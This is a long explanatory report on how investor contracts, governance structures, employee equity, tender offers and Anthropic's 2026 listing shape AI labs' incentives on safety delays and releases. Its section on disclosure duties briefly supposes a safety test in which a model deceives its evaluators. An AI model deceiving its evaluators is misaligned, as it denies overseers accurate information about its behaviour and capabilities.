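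SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, set a shorter deadline for a larger sum. On 1 April 2025 it announced a commitment of up to $40 billion, $10 billion of which it planned to pass on to co-investors. If OpenAI did not complete the restructuring by 31 December 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion, so up to $20 billion was at stake, about three times the whole 2024 round. OpenAI completed the restructuring two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion in December.

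These terms gave investors leverage over OpenAI, because they could withhold or reclaim their money if it did not change its corporate form. No known condition in either deal set a release date, shortened testing or changed the safety framework. The full contracts are private, so such a condition could exist.

The investors did not insist on control. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer run the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank still paid in full, so it evidently cared more about owning ordinary shares than about who appointed the directors.

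Reuters reported that Thrive Capital's terms in the 2024 round let it invest up to another $1 billion at the same price in 2025 if OpenAI met a revenue target. This put only weak pressure on OpenAI to sell faster. Thrive would have gained the most from meeting the target, because it could then have bought shares at a $157 billion valuation when others valued the company at $300 billion. OpenAI could raise the same money elsewhere at a better price.

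### What directors owe, and who can sue them

OpenAI's operating company became a Delaware public benefit corporation, which Anthropic already was. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each deserves. A director meets this duty if the decision was informed, the director had no personal interest in it, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.

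Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. At the share price of 30 November 2026, $2 million bought about 18,800 shares. The listing therefore gave many more people the right to sue, including those who think the company is too reckless and those who think it is too slow.

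Shareholders would probably lose a lawsuit over either a delay or a release. A board that held a model back for six weeks after hearing about a security weakness would easily pass the test of sound judgment. So would a board that read the same report, decided the safeguards were good enough and released the model on time. The law permits caution but does not require it. Anthropic made this point in 2023, when it said that the legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

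Directors of ordinary corporations also have wide discretion, and could defend most delays as good for the company's reputation. The public benefit form matters more when a delay is worthwhile overall but bad for shareholders. In the earlier example of the half-point delay, an ordinary board would have to argue that shareholders gained in the end, while a public benefit corporation's board can openly count the $71 billion that outsiders are spared.

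### The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI

The restructuring needed the cooperation of the two attorneys general, who supervise charities in their states, and both attached conditions on safety. Kathleen Jennings of Delaware set out the main ones in October 2025. On questions of safety and security, directors of OpenAI's operating company may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

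These conditions are stricter than the balancing duty because they exclude shareholders' financial interests instead of weighing them against other interests. A public official also backs them. The investors' deadlines may have helped produce the conditions, since OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if the attorneys general did not agree by the end of the year.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that the new arrangement changes much. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on that board. The committee can stop a release but has no duty to do so in any particular case. Fried also expects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable price. Investors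 could then weaken the safety conditions, without breaking them, by offering less for the shares.

### Anthropic's notes and Google's milestones

Anthropic raised much of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion on a note that converts at a valuation of $183 billion. If Anthropic is worth $965 billion, the investor's shares are worth about $5.3 billion, before dilution. If Anthropic falls in value instead, the investor can still ask for the $1 billion back, ahead of the shareholders.

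Anthropic recorded large charges because such notes rose in value, which meant the company owed its noteholders something worth more. No cash left the company, and The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) distinguishes this headline loss from the economic one. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* notes that Anthropic's prospectus attributed the charges to the company's higher valuation.

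The notes affect safety through the incentives they give investors. An investor whose note has risen fivefold stands to lose about as much from a delay as a shareholder does, because the right to repayment is worth little by comparison. An investor whose note is still close to its original value might prefer riskier choices than a shareholder would, because the right to repayment limits the loss if an ordinary product fails, though not if a disaster leaves the company unable to repay anyone.

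Most of the large partners who hold such instruments have little say. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that the notes were converting into nonvoting preferred shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's contract limits its stake in Anthropic to 15%.

Google's other terms could affect Anthropic's conduct more directly. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, $10 billion at once and $30 billion contingent on milestones. This is the clearest known case of an investor in Anthropic paying by results, but Fortune does not specify the milestones, and they are not public. The effect on safety depends entirely on what they are. A target for revenue or computing use would give Anthropic a reason to release models sooner, while a target for finishing a data centre would not. Any such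 pressure has probably eased, since the Legal 500 lists $30 billion from Google and $42 billion from Broadcom in note agreements that Anthropic signed while regulators were reviewing its prospectus.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its common stock into five classes. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
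|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters only | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, with a single share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |

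The founders' percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic issues. It has no expiry date, but it lapses once enough founders have left. Anthropic added this founder share late. According to The Legal 500, the first draft of the prospectus did not include it, and the main protection against investors was the Trust's power over the board.

Anthropic's suppliers bought Class N shares, which have no votes. Chip makers bought theirs privately alongside the IPO, and Google and Microsoft bought some too, for about $26 billion in all, according to NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026). Class N shares generally become Class A shares, which have votes, when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the partners could transfer voting power that they could not use themselves.

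In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for a director elected by its newer investors, so that the board would always hear their views. Investors no longer have that guarantee in the listed company, where the founders' share outvotes everyone else in the election of every director the Trust does not choose. An investor can still sit on the board, but only if the founders agree.

### A dispute over delaying a model

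If Amodei wanted to hold back a model for six weeks and every outside shareholder objected, he would get his way. The shareholders could not order him to release it, because Delaware law leaves the running of the company to the board. They could vote for different directors, but the founders would outvote them 50.1% to 49.9%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* also lists the founders as owning about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. If those were all issued shares, they would add roughly six percentage points to the founders' side. The outside shareholders could sue, but the court would apply the lenient test described above.

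Amodei, the chief executive, might not win a disagreement with the Trust. Suppose the founders want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. The Trust cannot dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can choose directors who will. It has to fill its seats first. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trust controlled four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty. Because the chief executive broke ties, Amodei would have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had voted for a delay and the other three against it.

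That describes the board before the listing, and the trustees could restore their majority by filling the empty seat. The founders also have some influence over the choice of directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq exempts companies under this kind of control from some of its independence rules, and Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations committee.

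The founders could also disagree about how to use the Class F share. Each continuing founder has one vote on it, so four of the seven can direct it. If they tie, which could happen if one leaves and the other six split evenly, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, so outside shareholders would decide the result. They would still be voting on directors and shareholder proposals, not on whether to release a particular model.

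### Ending the Trust

The Trust can check the founders only as long as nobody can abolish it. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust had a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the required majority grows over time. They present the failsafe as protecting stockholders if the trustees misuse their power. Groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can also sue to enforce the trust agreement.

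Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think the power to end the Trust makes the arrangement workable. They cite Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, as a warning. Its owner, Unilever, had agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales through its Israeli licensee. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the months that followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, the outcome the board had tried to prevent. Fried argues that trustees who know investors can remove them will not go as far as that board did, and so are less likely to provoke a reaction that leaves the mission worse off.

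The same threat could discourage the trustees from stopping a dangerous release. Fried expects them to "back off" if investors strongly dislike their plans. That is an advantage if the trustees are wrong, but a serious weakness if they are right, because investors would object most to expensive decisions.

It is also doubtful whether outside investors still have this power. loops found no way in the company's pre-listing charter for stockholders to override the Trust without its consent, and concluded that any such power must come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. If the Class F share's votes count under that agreement, outside investors cannot reach a simple majority, let alone a supermajority. If only shares with a right to profits count, the founders hold about a tenth of the total and outsiders could prevail.

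The newsletter writer thezvi concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would use their Class E shares, which Anthropic issues almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. On this reading, the power to remove the trustees has moved from investors to insiders. That makes investor pressure less of a worry, but also means the Trust could not reliably stop a release that both founders and employees wanted.

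### Pressing a lab without a vote

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows that investors can have power over a lab without voting rights. Its investors had no right to elect or remove any of the nonprofit's directors, who dismissed Altman because they had lost confidence in him. He was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who had shares of their own to protect. Two of the three outside directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. The dispute was about who ran the company, not a particular model, so it is better evidence of investors' power than of what they want done about safety.

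Seeking investment can have a similar effect before any investor makes a demand. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

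His main reason was the cost of staying at the frontier. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, as Anthropic had before, because whoever controlled them could gain power over the technology. But he argued that a purely financial stake carried much less of that danger. Rivals were already taking money from the region, so by refusing it Anthropic would give up an advantage without keeping the funds out of the industry.

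Amodei himself wrote that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give the investors "some soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. He worried that Anthropic might not be able to raise the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests. He proposed finding out how much it could raise without conceding anything, and holding firm if investors asked for more.

After the memo, the Qatar Investment Authority took part in Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX joined later rounds. No known term gave either of them a say over releases or safety policy. The memo is therefore good evidence that a need for capital can change what a founder is willing to do, but it isn't evidence that an investor changed a safety decision. It is also weak evidence about the effect of required returns, because Amodei would have faced the same choice with funders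 who accepted a lower return but had less money to offer.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's practical decisions more than its formal safety rules do. The memo partly fits that claim, since Amodei gave both as reasons for his decision about whose money to take. But that decision is very different from cutting a safety test short, and he named the concession he did not want to make.

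Founder control protects a lab best when the lab does not need to raise more money. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The IPO then raised about $91.6 billion for Anthropic itself before fees, according to NTV, after the banks took up an option to buy extra shares. The private sale brought in another $26 billion. Together that is about $249 billion, before anything Anthropic has spent or earned since June, which would cover the next year's computing commitments more than three times over. An investor's threat to skip the next round would have had far more effect in July 2025 than after the listing. The protection is temporary, since Anthropic's commitments for later years are far larger than its cash.

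The $11 billion OpenAI collected in November 2026 would cover about three months of operating losses at the third quarter's rate, although it presumably still had money from its March round. OpenAI's directors are under stricter legal conditions on safety than Anthropic's, but they will probably have to raise money from investors again sooner.

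## Employee shares and secondary sales

AI labs pay their staff partly in shares, so the people who test a lab's models and write its safeguards are often also investors in the company. Some of this pay comes as options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and some as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. Both usually vest over several years, meaning employees earn them gradually and lose any unvested portion when they leave.

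An employee's equity stake can be worth much more than their salary. Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher at OpenAI, confirmed in court in May 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, had asked about it in cross-examination, presumably to suggest that Achiam had a reason to take the company's side. An employee with that much equity has the same reason to side with the company when a colleague proposes delaying a model.

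### What a pending sale changes

A private company's shares have no daily price, so an employee who argues for a delay cannot see what it costs anyone. A tender offer sets a price and a date for the sale. Everyone who plans to sell knows that the buyers can usually lower their offer or withdraw before they pay.

Suppose an engineer can sell $1 million of shares in a tender offer that closes next month, and thinks that raising a safety objection would add 10 percentage points to the chance that the buyers withdraw. If they withdrew, she could perhaps sell the shares later for half the price. The objection would then cost her $50,000 on average, which she might accept. But if 700 colleagues have the same amount at stake, it would cost them an average of $35 million in total, and she has to keep working with them.

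An employee could also wait and object after the sale has closed. Waiting does little harm if the model is months from release. It does more harm if the release comes first, or if the company always has another sale planned.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI was close to completing a sale of employee shares when its board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day.

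Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, three times the valuation that April. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and might have closed the following month. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price, according to the excerpt The Loadstar reprinted.

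Thrive went ahead with its offer on the assumption that Altman would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, but it had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without him. Other investors considered writing down their OpenAI shares to zero, seemingly to put pressure on the board. A write-down would have cost them no cash, but it would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise more money.

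Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it.

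Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale resumed immediately after Altman got his job back late on Tuesday. The sale covered up to $1 billion of stock, according to Best of AI, or about $1.3 million for each of the 770 employees if they were the only sellers. OpenAI gave staff an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to take part, according to HRKatha. The sale closed in February at the original $86 billion valuation, so Altman's removal and return did not change the price employees received.

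### Money, loyalty and the board's silence

OpenAI employees later told Business Insider that few of them wanted to work for Microsoft, partly because they would have lost the chance to sell shares at the new valuation. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but they doubted that it would match the shares, according to Best of AI's summary of Business Insider's report. Staff who cared only about money would therefore have preferred Altman's return to OpenAI over joining him at Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) interprets the employees' threat to leave as a negotiating tactic.

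But staff who were loyal to Altman, or who feared that the company would collapse, would have wanted the same thing. The number of signatures doesn't show which motive was stronger, because nearly everyone signed and most of the staff probably held shares. It also overstates how many people were enthusiastic, since some felt pressure to sign, and anyone who didn't sign could expect Altman to notice if he came back.

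The signatories gave a different reason. They accused the directors of providing no evidence against Altman, negotiating in bad faith and being willing to destroy the company, according to Fortune (2023). Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, testified in 2026 that they had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor" and not on any single event, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The employees heard almost none of this in time, so they had to weigh a known loss of money against a complaint that nobody would explain.

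Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed the letter even though her later testimony about Altman's honesty resembled Toner's. Sutskever also signed, and when he changed sides he wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, but he did not say he had been wrong about Altman. Both seem to have decided that keeping the company together was more important than the complaint about Altman.

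The board's silence was probably the main reason staff turned against it, while the pending share sale made them more united and more impatient. A board with a specific, documented complaint about safety would have started with more support. But employees would still have stood to lose a large payment due within weeks, and the buyer would still have expected to pay only if the board backed down.

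### Exit agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI could also use employees' shares against them after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and never to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose shares that had already vested. (At the time these were "profit participation units", OpenAI's substitute for ordinary shares.)

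Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He told the New York Times that he had been prepared to give up about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. Few people would give up that much to speak freely, and the amount at stake rose with the company's valuation. Shares worth $1 million in April 2023 were worth about $3 million by February 2024.

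Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares and to bar former employees from selling them. Barring sales is nearly as severe as confiscation, since shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can never sell them.

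OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, released former employees from the ban unless both sides had agreed not to criticize each other, and told them it would not cancel their vested shares. It took longer to change the rules on selling shares. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI had limited former employees to $2 million each in at least two tender offers, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Later that month, the company said it would treat both groups the same.

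These terms silenced at least some critics who knew how OpenAI handled safety. No investor is known to have asked for the terms, so they are not evidence that outside shareholders wanted that result.

### Sales at both labs since 2024

Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares by June 2026, according to estimates from The Information cited in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Without such sales, employees may owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell, and may leave for rivals, which are always hiring. When OpenAI's staff sold shares in October 2025, Meta was offering some researchers nine-figure pay, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI*.

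OpenAI's employee share sales have grown with its valuation. Staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026, when OpenAI bought the shares itself, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. In June the company had planned to base the buyback price on its pre-money valuation of $730 billion, but it used the post-money figure of $852 billion, which gave sellers 17% more.

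When a company buys the shares itself, no outside buyer can withdraw at the last moment, as Thrive could have done in 2023. But the company uses up cash, and the August purchase cost OpenAI about as much as two months of operating losses at the third quarter's rate.

Anthropic has held fewer sales. In May 2025 it bought back several hundred million dollars of shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion. People with at least two years at the company could sell a fifth of their holdings, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 it lined up outside investors to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, and sellers needed only one year at the company, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. Former employees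 could sell both times.

### Employee wealth after Anthropic's listing

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each, using an estimate from CNBC. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), the estimate values 1.77 billion options and more than 1 billion restricted stock units at the IPO price and excludes the seven founders.

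Employees cannot spend most of this total yet. It is before tax and includes unvested awards. Employees had gained $119 billion on their options by the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Holdings also vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and that 96% hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm that counts only vested shares but includes former staff, finds about 2,800 people with more than $1 million.

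Most companies bar staff from selling shares for three to six months after an IPO, a period called the lock-up. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. Together with directors and other insiders, they could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the IPO price. They can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026.

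The next release, due on 15 December 2026, will free up to 303 million more shares for trading, worth about $32 billion at the 30 November closing price. It is one step in a schedule that runs until late 2027, although *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) describes it as the end of the lock-up. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the December shares belong to investors with less than 0.5% of the company. That fits the schedule for employees, most of whom have to wait for the annual results. But Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* counts current and former employees among those covered by the early releases, so some of the December sellers may be staff.

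After the first two opportunities to sell, most employees have to fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. This makes it hard for someone who learns of a dangerous flaw to sell before the public hears about it. It also spreads employees' sales over many dates, so one badly timed safety announcement should cost them less than in a tender offer, where they sell on a single day.

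The shares now have a public price. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if staff make safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have a reason to press the company. Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects so much new wealth to raise "egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

Anthropic announced its six-week training delay about two weeks before the December release. This is weak evidence against the idea that an approaching sale discourages a lab from making such announcements, because the founders can't sell most of their shares until much later. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the IPO for roughly $280 million, less than 2% of their stake. They can sell up to 29% of their locked shares by mid-May 2027, and most of the rest about six months after that.

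### Vesting dates and cuts in investment

Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen studied chief executives of listed American companies to test whether the date on which people can sell their shares affects how they run a company. They first reported the results in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (2013) and published a later version, *Equity Vesting and Investment*, in 2017. For each executive, they calculated how much the value of the shares and options due to vest in the coming year would change with the share price, and compared that with growth in the company's research and development spending.

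Executives may sell shares because they know that the company has few good projects left, in which case research would have fallen even without the sales. To avoid this problem, the study used the amount due to vest rather than the amount sold. Boards had set the vesting dates years earlier, when they granted the shares, so the dates are unlikely to depend on the company's investment opportunities at the time of vesting.

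The 2013 version compared a company at the 25th percentile of vesting equity with one at the 75th. Growth in research spending was lower at the second company by 0.11% of total assets. That difference was 37% of the average growth in research spending, or $11 million a year for a company with $10 billion in assets. Adding advertising and capital expenditure gave similar results. Companies whose chief executives had more equity vesting were also more likely to beat analysts' profit forecasts by a narrow margin.

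This is the best evidence that the dates on which people can sell shares affect business decisions as well as the timing of their trades. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. Most lab employees, unlike chief executives, cannot cut a budget themselves. Cutting research also raises this year's profit, but investors in labs are mostly paying for growth, so a lab's chief executive who wanted a higher share price might rush a release rather than cut research. Nobody has repeated the study with safety spending. If the same pattern holds at Anthropic, pressure on its founders should be greatest around May and November 2027, when they can sell large amounts of stock.

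### When cashing out makes it easier to object

Selling shares can also make employees freer to criticize their lab. Suppose an employee has $10 million in vested shares and $500,000 in savings, and would be equally upset by each halving of her wealth. If the shares became worthless, her wealth would halve more than four times. If she had first sold $2 million of them, ignoring tax, it would halve only about twice, so the loss would feel less than half as bad. She could also live on the proceeds for years if she resigned in protest. Regular tender offers may therefore produce more critics in the long run, even if each one discourages criticism in the weeks before it closes.

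The effect is weaker for people with large unvested awards. An employee who received options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 would have about $66 million of stock once the options vest, according to a New York Times analysis in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* (Weinberg). If half has not vested, she would forfeit about $33 million by resigning. She can speak up without resigning, but only if she is confident the company will not dismiss her for it.

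Many Anthropic employees also plan to give much of their money away. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic adds three shares for every one they pledge, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Later joiners can pledge up to a quarter, and Anthropic adds one share for each. An employee who pledges shares has less to gain personally from a high share price, which might make her more willing to accept a delay.

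Anthropic's match can also make an employee more concerned about the share price. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in vested shares and pledges half, and the charity receives shares worth $20 million including Anthropic's contribution. If the price falls by 10% before anyone sells, the charity loses $2 million and she loses $500,000. Without the pledge, she would have lost $1 million. If she cares about the charity's money as much as her own, the pledge makes the fall two and a half times as bad for her.

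Someone like that presumably also cares about the people an unsafe model could harm. She might well vote for the half-point delay in the earlier example, even though it costs shareholders money, but only if she believes it reduces the risk. If she doubts that, she would see every week of waiting as money taken from a good cause.

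## What a stock-market listing changes

Before November 2026, Anthropic's share price changed only when the company raised money or arranged a sale for its staff, so months could pass before investors' reactions to its decisions affected the price. Now the price can change every trading day. Anthropic also has to publish quarterly results, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them about a safety problem that affects the company's value. Outside shareholders still don't have enough votes to overrule the founders, so any new pressure has to come through the share price or the courts.

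### The offering of November 2026

Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The company sold 956.4 million shares and its founders sold 23.6 million, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion from the shares it sold, and the private sale to chip makers and cloud companies added $26 billion. Investors had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record* reports that more than half of the institutions that bid got none.

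The first trade was at $111.50. The price reached $115 and then closed at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, so anyone who bought at the open had lost 13% by the end of the day. On 24 and 25 November the shares fell below the $83 issue price. Investors from the May round had paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), and would still have been about 40% ahead at $83. The shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November.

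Anthropic would have raised about $13.6 billion more if it had sold its shares at the first day's closing price. But a lower issue price helps a lab that may want to slow down, because buyers then need less growth to earn their return. Amodei said shortly before the listing that the best advice he had received was "Never let your company be worth a single dollar more than it's really worth." However, a company controls only the price at which it sells. People who bought from other investors at $97 or $111 need enough growth to earn their return at those prices.

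### Why the reported market values differ

Anthropic's share price rose by almost 10% between the close on its first day of trading and the close on 30 November. The valuation given in press reports fell from about $1.75 trillion to about $1.42 trillion over the same period because the reports used different share counts.

By Freedom Bunker's count, about 13.2 billion shares existed after the offering. A fully diluted count adds 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion unvested stock units and 2.05 billion shares that Anthropic has set aside for future grants, for a total of about 18.1 billion. Multiplying each count by the share price gives these values:

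| Date | Share price | Existing shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, issue price | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $1.47 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.42 trillion | $1.94 trillion |

The last row includes the 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, a number from Moran's (2026) *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Small differences from published figures come from rounding. For example, WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* gives $2.01 trillion for the first trade.

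The existing-share figure understates what Anthropic is worth to everyone with a claim on it, since employees will turn most of their options and units into shares. The fully diluted figure is too high because it includes shares that nobody has received. Excluding those shares, the value at the issue price was about $1.33 trillion.

### A daily price and quarterly results

Investors can now sell within seconds of hearing about a delay, but it will often be hard to tell from the price what they thought of it. By the earlier estimate, a six-week delay should take about 1.6% off the price, or $1.70 a share at $106.45. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 on 25 November, then rose by more than 28% by the close on 30 November. When the price moves that much, a chief executive could easily blame a delay for an unrelated fall, or miss a real reaction.

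Quarterly results also make a delay look more expensive than it is. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). If all of that growth had depended on new models, and a delay had pushed everything back six weeks, revenue would have been about $14.2 billion, because growth of 47% in 13 weeks is about 19% in six weeks. A delay that costs shareholders 1.6% of the company's value would have appeared in the accounts as a 16% shortfall in revenue. Much of the computing bill would have stayed the same, so the operating loss for the quarter could have been more than $3 billion instead of $567 million.

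A patient investor would see that most of the missing revenue was only delayed. An investor who suspected that customers were leaving might not believe this, and the accounts alone would not show who was right. Anthropic could explain the delay, but investors might doubt the explanation because companies with weak sales also offer them.

Analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts, and investors judge each set of results against them. Analysts don't yet agree about Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) cites a fair value of $92 a share from Morningstar and a two-year target of $155 from Melius Research. The shares would have to rise about 21% a year to get from $106.45 to $155 in two years. Analysts cannot make Anthropic do anything, but if the company adopts such a target as its own, releasing a model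 late would mean missing the target.

Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index 15 trading days after listing, around 10 December 2026. If it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares however careful or reckless it is, and they cannot sell in protest while it stays in the index. They are therefore unlikely to press for quick returns, as shareholders are often assumed to do. They also will not reward good safety practice by bidding up the share price, even though they have more reason than most investors to want it because they own the whole market.

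### Disclosure duties and lawsuits

American law forbids a listed company to mislead investors about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, but it does not require the company to publish everything its safety testers find. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter, so even an unlikely disaster can be material. For example, a 2% chance of losing the whole company would be an expected loss of about $28 billion for Anthropic's shareholders.

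A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule would probably apply if someone stole the files that make up one of Anthropic's models, but no such rule covers a test in which a model deceived its evaluators. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence is fraud under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Investors who sue under that rule must also show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless.

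They need no such proof to sue over a false statement in the offering documents under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. But damages are measured from no higher than the offering price, so someone who paid $111.50 for an Anthropic share offered at $83 can claim only for a fall below $83. The Supreme Court also held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers must show their shares came from the registered offering. Anthropic's employees were also selling shares on the first day, so many people who bought on the exchange may be unable to show this.

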